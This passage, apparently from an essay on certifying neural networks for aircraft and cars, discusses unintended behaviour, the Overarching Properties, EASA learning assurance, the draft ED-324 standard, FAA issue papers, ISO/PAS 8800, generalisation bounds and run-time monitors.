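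Engineers also disagree about whether to call such errors unintended behaviour. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has used the term in meetings with industry for a model's output on inputs outside the operational design domain. By that definition, a false alarm at an empty crossing is intended behaviour, though erroneous, because crossings are part of any city's roads and so fall inside the domain. Cofer uses the term more broadly, to include wrong answers between the training examples, large changes in output after small disturbances, and failures near the edge of the domain. The broader use suits certification better, because a shortcut is most dangerous in conditions where the operator has good reason to trust the system.

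### One dataset behind all three concepts

In a conventional project, the evidence for the three concepts comes from partly separate work. System engineers write the requirements, programmers write the code, and testers derive their tests from the requirements. A mistake by one group has a fair chance of conflicting with another group's work.

In many machine-learning projects, the specification, the implementation and the tests all come from the same data. If that data includes no pedestrians away from crossings, the specification omits this case, training doesn't discourage the network from relying on crossings to detect pedestrians, and the tests can't reveal whether it does. The three look like independent evidence but share a weakness, like a camera and radar that both fail in heavy rain.

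Poor understanding makes this worse because reviewers have to rely more on tests. A reviewer who understood how the pedestrian detector works would object to the weight it gives to crossings before anyone ran a test. Without that understanding, the reviewer has only the test results, which are perfect and so don't reveal the problem.

A mathematical proof can also miss the shortcut, because it covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Engineers could prove that adding a person-shaped outline never lowers the detector's score. This is true for every input because the outline's weight of 0.4 is positive, but the proof doesn't cover the effect of crossings. A better property would be that painting a crossing on the road never changes the detector's answer. The verifier would immediately find a counterexample, but engineers would have to suspect that crossings affect the answer before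 they would think to check this property.

### When one kind of evidence can replace another

Strong evidence for one concept can still make up for weak evidence for another if at least one of three conditions holds.

One condition is that the right answers come from a source other than the training data. The ACAS Xu tables are such a source, so a shortcut in one of the networks that replaced them would show up as a disagreement with the tables, even though nobody can interpret the weights.

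Another is that the network has few enough inputs, all with clear meanings, for tests or proofs to cover its whole operating range. Cofer suggests that such networks could be acceptable even at Level A. Developers would have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He excludes networks that process images.

In 2023, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used the proof tool Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that, as expected, the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The rule that exposed this fault came from people who knew what a pilot should do, so it did not depend on the training data.

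The remaining condition is that ordinary software can detect a bad output and switch to a safe alternative, which engineers call run-time assurance. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centre line. Conventional monitors made their own estimates from satellite positioning, the aircraft's acceleration and a hand-written program that finds lines in images. The monitors could slow or stop the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

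The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and did so again when the engineers trained the network on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer argues that a network may have unintended behaviour as long as the system around it stops that behaviour from affecting safety. The monitors that prevent the harm have written requirements and traceable code, so reviewers can certify them in the usual way.

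He also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because satellite positioning locates the aircraft without interpreting a picture. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report that assesses run-time assurance, still calls for more research on real-time monitoring.

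None of the conditions holds for a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and relies on a neural network to identify from camera images which one is a person. No table contains the right answer for every scene. The input consists of pixels, so neither tests nor proofs can cover the full range of possible inputs. Radar can confirm that both obstacles exist, but a monitor that could identify the person would already do the job the developers needed the network for.

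### A different division: the Overarching Properties

Cheng and colleagues' three concepts have no separate place for unintended behaviour, but another scheme, the Overarching Properties, does. It began at an FAA-sponsored workshop in December 2015, where people from industry and government looked for a small set of properties that would justify approving any product for use on an aircraft. Holloway published the result for NASA in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019).

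| Property | What the developer has to show | Nearest of Cheng and colleagues' concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour captures what the stakeholders need, correctly and completely | Specification validity |
| Correctness | The product matches that description in all foreseeable operating conditions | Implementation correctness |
| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety | None |

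Understandability does not appear in the table because the scheme does not treat it as a goal. Developers need something like traceability only if they refine the description in several stages, in which case they have to define how they will show that the stages agree. The properties are meant as an alternative to DO-178C, which companies could keep using if they prefer.

Holloway explains that the scheme tolerates parts nobody asked for because a developer may want to reuse an existing component but need only half of its functions. The other half is acceptable if it does no harm. Under the same rule, the `Ground_Test` line could stay if the developers showed that a stuck switch could not silence the warning in flight.

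The argument for this division is that passengers are at risk from what a product does, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Suppose engineers proved that a network gave the same advice as the ACAS Xu tables for every possible input. If the tables were sound, the network could have all three properties, and it is hard to say what danger explaining its neurons would remove.

Innocuity also requires developers to argue explicitly that nothing extra is harmful, instead of relying on traces and coverage to reveal anything that is. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, describe how this helped with a network that monitors the battery of an aircraft recorder's backup power supply. The developers showed innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because they could not demonstrate that their data were representative. Applying the scheme showed which part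 of the argument was missing. But the application was at Level D, where a failure has only minor effects, so innocuity was probably the easiest of the three to show.

Nobody has proved that the three properties are enough for certification. Since 2016, their supporters have challenged sceptics to describe a product that has all three but should not fly. Holloway reported in 2019 that nobody had done so, but accepted that this is not proof. He added that nobody has proved the existing approach sufficient either, although it has an impressive safety record.

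### Whether innocuity is any easier to show

The main objection to using this scheme for neural networks is that innocuity concerns the parts of a product that the description does not require, and nobody can identify those parts in a network. In the pedestrian detector, the weight on crossings causes the wrong answers but is also necessary for the correct ones, so the definition, read literally, might not apply to it.

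Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, study a hypothetical Level A system that uses cameras to line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. Rather than search the network's parts for unintended behaviour, their FAA-sponsored study treats anything the network does that could contribute to a hazard as a failure condition, including an ordinary mistake on an ordinary image it has not seen before. Developers must list all such conditions and write a requirement to deal with each one.

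Some of these requirements cannot apply to the network itself, because a network that has misread an image has no other information to reveal the error. Paul and colleagues therefore allow requirements on the equipment that receives the network's output. In their example, three cameras feed three separate networks, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Like the monitors in the taxiing demonstration, this check is meant to contain bad behaviour without explaining it.

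The rule is only a simple illustration, and it would miss a mistake that all three networks made, for instance because they were trained on the same morning images.

The argument also depends on a complete list of failure conditions. If the list is complete and every entry has an effective remedy, the network can do no unacceptable harm. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove the list is complete when a system operates in the real world. Innocuity is therefore at least as hard to show for a complex network as the absence of unintended functions was under DO-178C. The scheme adds a clear statement of what developers still have to show, and lets them use the rest of the aircraft to show it.

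Understanding a network may still help engineers complete the list of failure conditions. If they know that a detector relies on crossings, they can add "person away from a crossing", which they would otherwise have to think of unaided. Paul and colleagues leave open whether arguments based on the Overarching Properties could use explanations of how a network works.

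## What certification standards now ask for instead

Aviation authorities have mostly kept the step-by-step process of DO-178C and added steps for data and training. Little of this is final as of October 2026. Europe has a proposed rule and an unpublished standard, while the FAA decides case by case. Both European and US authorities also limit how much harm a network's failure may cause, and they have dropped some of the old requirements only because of that limit.

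### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, developers take planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to inputs outside the training data, and be robust. Under learning assurance, a wrong label or a gap in the images counts as a development error, as well as the errors in requirements, design and code that developers look for under DO-178C.

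Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side through tests of ever larger parts of the system. A 2020 report for EASA turned the V into a W, and EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, lays out the steps. In simplified form, engineers do the following:

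1. Give the machine-learning component its own requirements.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Choose the network's architecture and the training settings.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model.
6. Convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft.
7. Verify the converted model and integrate it.
8. Check the data and the learning process independently.
9. Verify the component's requirements, then those of the system.

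The trained model sits at the middle peak of the W, and engineers verify it on both sides of that peak because the network installed on the aircraft may differ slightly from the one they trained. For example, if the aircraft's computer stores weights in steps of 1/128, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.367, and thousands of such changes could add up. EASA's objective LM-06 requires developers to document every conversion and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

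### Data and the operating domain

For specification validity, EASA mainly adds objectives for data. Developers must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and check their datasets against those definitions (DM-07 and DM-08). They must also define the operational design domain (ODD) and show that the data represent it.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes EASA's demanding request for evidence that the operational design domain (ODD) contains no safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each parameter. Developers can then count the data points in each box and check how stable the model's behavior is there.

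In a hypothetical landing system that works from camera images, six numbers fix the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. Dividing each number's range into ten bands gives a million boxes. Adding time of day, visibility, runway width and wetness, again with ten bands each, gives ten billion. A camera taking ten pictures a second, each in a new box, would need about 32 years to put one picture in every box. Developers can exclude boxes that no aircraft could occupy, such as a steep bank just above the ground, but many would remain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* accordingly calls the evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle.

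Reviewers can use the boxes to find gaps that they can judge, such as "dusk, wet runway, low visibility", but not to find a parameter that nobody thought to include. The same is true of Aravantinos and Diehl's domain coverage model.

### Error bounds and stability

EASA still has developers show correctness by testing against requirements. They choose performance metrics and measure the model on independent data that reflect real operation (LM-02 and LM-05). LM-04 also requires a quantified generalisation bound, which DO-178C does not. This bound is a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than it did on the developers' data.

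A simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a finished network makes errors on some share of n independent test images, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most that share plus

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. With 10,000 test images, ε is about 1.2 percentage points. Developers need about 1.5 million images to reduce it to 0.1 percentage points.

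The formula holds only if the test images played no part in choosing the network. A bound calculated from the training data must account for training having picked this network from a vast number of others. In the simplest version, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ), where M is the number of networks that training could have produced. The largest lane-change network has 15,840 weights in its four hidden layers. If each weight is stored in 8 bits, M is at least 2 to the power of 126,720. With 100,000 training examples, ε is then 66 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing ε to one point would take about 440 million examples.

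Tighter bounds exist, but the example shows why meeting LM-04 is partly a research problem. Every bound of this kind also assumes independent data from the same mix of conditions as real operation, which image collections seldom provide. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find workable methods. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, researchers still needed to identify efficient and practicable means of compliance for several areas of the agency's guidance.

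EASA also asks for evidence that the model is stable and robust across the whole ODD, including rare cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot supply this evidence, since no finite set of tests covers a large input space, and gives this as a reason for research on formal verification. A stable model can still be wrong, however. The detector that relied on painted crossings would miss a person elsewhere on the road every time, even if the picture changed slightly.

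### Explanations in place of traces

EASA asks developers to record how they produced each version of the model, from raw data to deployed weights, and to provide explanations, instead of tracing weights to requirements. In September 2026 it told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be difficult to describe fully through the flow-down of requirements (EASA, 2026).

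EASA wants explanations for developers and certifiers, and also for pilots and controllers. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention architectures that are easier to interpret, and heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. They also report that EASA allows for cases where nobody can fully understand the model's internal logic, and expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

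This demand is much weaker than the old one. A reviewer can ask for the reason behind every line of the fuel warning's code, but for a network can ask for an explanation with "the appropriate level of detail", or for a monitor or a backup if the developers have no explanation. In EASA's September account, transparency and explainability consist of information about the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Developers could provide all of this without anyone having examined the network's neurons.

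The concession is defensible because current methods of interpreting networks are too unreliable to support a certification argument, and a good monitor protects passengers even if no one can interpret the weights. But it makes understandability a replaceable means to safety, whereas Cheng and colleagues had treated it as a goal in itself.

### From guidance to rules

The objectives come from a series of EASA concept papers. The second paper, from 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work together with them (Level 2). These levels describe the human's role and are separate from design assurance levels, which describe the harm a failure could do. In the paper's foreword, EASA calls the objectives usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

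EASA's concept papers can still bind an individual applicant. When a company proposes something that the existing certification rules do not adequately cover, EASA can impose a special condition. It responded to a proposal to put a neural network in a small aeroplane with the special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). The condition's single operative sentence requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper and to plan the development accordingly. EASA's stated reason was the lack of adequate rules on explainability and ethics. It listed unintended functions and the limits of human comprehension among the wider challenges.

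EASA is drafting general rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas, such as aircraft certification and air traffic management. Until EASA completes both, certification relies on the concept papers and special conditions.

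EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also explores Level 3, where the human user may be far away or absent during the operation. Despite this wider scope, EASA has said that it will initially accept only networks trained offline with supervised learning, and none in items at Level A or B, where failures could do the most harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's stated reasons are limited operational experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques.

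There is no clear record of any European approval of a neural network for an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that an AI system for detecting other air traffic might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 account lists guidance, research and proposed rules but names no approved product, and it describes assistance to aircrew as something people are already exploring. EASA may have approved a system without mentioning it there, but it would have had good reason to report a first approval.

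### ED-324 and the machine learning constituent

DO-178C became a worldwide standard because one committee wrote it and both the FAA and EASA accepted it. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International has been trying since 2019 to write a machine learning standard that both agencies will accept. The document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

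The central idea is the machine learning constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, defines it as one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. The definition includes the processing because a network's behaviour depends on it. If an airborne computer shrinks camera images by a slightly different method from the one used in training, every image the network receives differs from those it learned from, even though its weights are correct.

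The constituent also marks the boundary between the new standard and the old ones. Above it, engineers assess safety and write system requirements largely as before. Inside it, they follow learning assurance with a W-shaped process like EASA's. Below it, programmers implement the finished model under DO-178C, which the committee leaves unchanged. They can trace each multiplication in the code to an operation in the model, which is how Dmitriev and colleagues had proposed to restore the lower half of the chain. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the old standards provide no way to check at that stage whether the implemented model still behaves like the trained one, which engineers can confirm only after they have put the parts together.

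The draft covers models that are trained on labelled data and do not change in service. Engineers must first carry out a functional hazard assessment, which identifies the possible effects of a failure of the function. If the assessment calls for a level above DAL C, they cannot use the document. The committee presents these limits as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the more practical reason that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on initial guidance for Levels A and B.

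A statistical argument also supports a ceiling at about Level C. For large aeroplanes, regulators want major failures (Level C) to occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, which developers can demonstrate by testing. The limit for hazardous failures (Level B) is a hundred times lower and would take decades of testing to demonstrate. Testing can therefore compensate for missing explanations better up to Level C than above it.

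According to the slides, a deployed model is software and therefore either correct or incorrect, but safety in machine learning means performance at a threshold, with some accepted error. These remarks seem to conflict, but they are consistent if the requirement itself includes an error rate. A detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians is then correct if the requirement allows 1 per cent, and somebody has to justify that number in the safety assessment. DO-178C has no objective for justifying it.

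The standard is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that on 2 October 2026 the committee's web page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE does not plan to publish the supporting information and worked examples until mid-2027. Applicants can consult drafts, but neither authority has a published text to recognise.

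EASA worries that ED-324 may arrive too late to support the agency's own rules. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy.

### The FAA and the altitude adviser

The FAA began with individual applications instead of general guidance. When existing rules do not settle a question about a project, the agency and the applicant can record the problem and the agreed way to show compliance in a formal document called an issue paper. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency favours static models over ones that keep learning in service and recommends starting with low-criticality functions.

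The leading example is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, the network that suggests cruising altitudes. It is a Level D system because it only gives advice and the pilot decides. Collins and the FAA chose it for that reason, so that they could work out what evidence a network needs without much risk to anyone. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what Collins submitted:

- a description of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain
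- an account of how engineers collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including their tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a means of compliance and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several of the agency's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

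Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the project that developers can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, and one of the three, Cofer, works for Collins. An issue paper only settles how an applicant may show compliance, before the product itself is approved. The case was also about as easy as such a case could be. The network is a surrogate, so engineers could compare its advice with that of the original algorithm. At Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements and requires no structural coverage, even of hand-written code. Descriptions of data and training may have reassured the FAA, but they therefore did not have to replace MC/DC or traces from low-level requirements to code.

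In meetings with industry, the FAA has described what it wants to know about any trained model:

| Characteristic | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good an output is |
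| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether data cover the whole range of valid inputs |

Applicants would turn these six characteristics into requirements for each system and show that the deployed model meets them. Data completeness belongs to specification validity, and nearly all the others belong to correctness. None of them concerns why the network works as it does. The roadmap is a little more demanding, since one of its principles requires applicants to show that people can either understand an AI system's decisions or oversee them. An applicant could still meet that principle with an opaque network and an attentive pilot.

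DO-178C concentrates on process because nobody can measure extreme reliability. The FAA's interest in the finished model reverses that reasoning, which makes sense at Levels C and D, where the targets are modest enough to measure. At Level A, the target would be beyond the limits of measurement that Butler and Finelli calculated, and the FAA would have to rely on process or proof again.

### Two networks for one sign

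Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel instead approached Level C through system design. In their case study, a network finds and reads airport signs in camera images so that a crew can check where the aircraft is on the ground. The first version was a single network at Level D. At Level C, they would also have had to identify derived requirements, which they had found practically infeasible.

ARP4754A, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets engineers build a Level C function from two independent Level D parts, provided that neither part can cause a major failure alone. One design applied this rule by using two dissimilar networks for the same task, with additional controls on the training data. Each network then needed only Level D evidence, and nobody had to trace anything inside either of them.

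Suppose, for illustration, that two networks each fail to read 3 per cent of signs correctly, and the system announces a sign only if both agree. If the failures are independent, both networks fail on the same sign 0.09 per cent of the time, and even then they mislead the crew only if they make the same mistake. However, the system gives no answer, or a wrong one, for about 6 per cent of signs, compared with 3 per cent for one network. If a third of each network's errors come from worn signs that both misread in the same way, the crew gets a wrong answer for at least 1 per cent of signs, more than ten times as often as if the failures were independent.

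The developers thus have to build a second network, provide the computing power to run it and accept a lower rate of useful answers. Their hardest task is to show that the two networks are independent, since different architectures do not help with signs that neither dataset contains. The second network also lowers the required level by only one. Under the same guideline, a Level B function needs two parts at Level C, so the developers would again need the requirements they could not write.

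Authorities would probably not accept the method at present. EASA does not allow a lower assurance level merely because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system. A developer could reply that the reduction is based on redundancy, not on the component's place in the system. On a strict reading, however, EASA's rule would require Level C evidence for both networks. The case study shows how a developer could make the argument within existing standards, but no authority has approved the sign reader on that basis.

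### Road vehicles

Carmakers have taken a similar approach, with less emphasis on an authority's approval. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify software and inspect its code. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, identifies five places where machine learning violates those assumptions.

ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctions, but a driver who trusts a good assistance system too much can be harmed even when nothing has malfunctioned. Neural networks also have their own kinds of faults, such as faults in the training set or the choice of architecture. A training set used as a specification is necessarily incomplete. A network that handles the whole task from camera to steering has no components with requirements that anyone could check. Many of the techniques that the standard recommends assume a conventional programming language.

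They proposed a remedy for each. For example, they recommended that ISO widen the definition of a hazard, accept partial specifications, and confine machine learning to individual components. They also recommended that it describe techniques by their purpose, so that developers of networks could look for other ways to achieve the same purpose.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a standard for harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough. Together, these standards address much of the complaint about hazards, because they cover harm that can occur without a fault in the usual sense, such as when a network misses a wheelchair user. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage datasets through a separate life cycle, and monitor the system's performance after it goes on sale. They bring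 the evidence together in an assurance argument, a structured case for why the system is safe enough. This is close to the 2017 advice on techniques, because developers can argue for any method that achieves the purpose.

Unlike ED-324, ISO/PAS 8800 sets no upper limit on criticality, so carmakers can apply it to a pedestrian detector that controls the brakes. But it leaves more to judgement. It does not specify an acceptable error rate or a required amount of data, so two companies could follow it and reach very different standards of evidence. It is also a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full ISO standard. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), a later report on testing such systems, contains no mandatory requirements.

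### Kept, replaced and avoided

In aviation, the fate of each classical demand depends on how critical the software is.

| Classical demand | What happens to it for a neural network |
|---|---|
| System requirements and a safety assessment | Kept, with requirements for data and the operating domain added |
| Tests against requirements | Kept, with error bounds and stability added |
| Traces from the model to the code that runs it | Kept |
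| Traces from requirements to the model's internal design | Replaced at Level C by records of data and training; not required at Level D |
| A reviewer's understanding of the design | Replaced by partial explanations, with monitors or other protection where these fall short |
| Decision coverage and MC/DC | Avoided, because the guidance excludes Levels A and B |

Confining networks to low criticality levels at first lets authorities learn from systems whose failures do little damage and avoid promising that a method works before anyone has used it. Aviation authorities have generally been candid about the limits of current methods. EASA acknowledges a lack of accepted techniques and does not claim to have found an equivalent of MC/DC.

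Methods for meeting the new demands lag behind the demands themselves, most clearly for generalisation bounds and complete coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). The objectives may be too strict, or applicants and certifiers may settle for weak evidence because nothing better exists. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that a company that has to satisfy EASA's and the FAA's objectives separately may decide that a useful network is not worth the cost of certifying.

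The restriction can also reduce safety. EASA itself says that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. A network that helped pilots avoid collisions better than any hand-written program might be limited to giving advice, or kept out of the aircraft, because a failure could be hazardous. Restricting the network sacrifices little safety when a conventional alternative is available. Otherwise, authorities have to compare the risk of an opaque network with the accidents it might have prevented, and their present guidance for Levels A and B includes no agreed way to do so.

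Experience at Level D will not automatically fill that gap. Years of good altitude advice would show that companies can manage datasets and that authorities can review them. But it would give almost no evidence about whether training records can replace traces, or what should replace MC/DC, since Level D software never needed traces or MC/DC. Level C would be a better test, because conventional software at that level requires low-level requirements and statement coverage. Authorities could give the same faulty network to two groups of reviewers, one with only its test results and the other with the full learning-assurance records as well, and count the faults each group finds.
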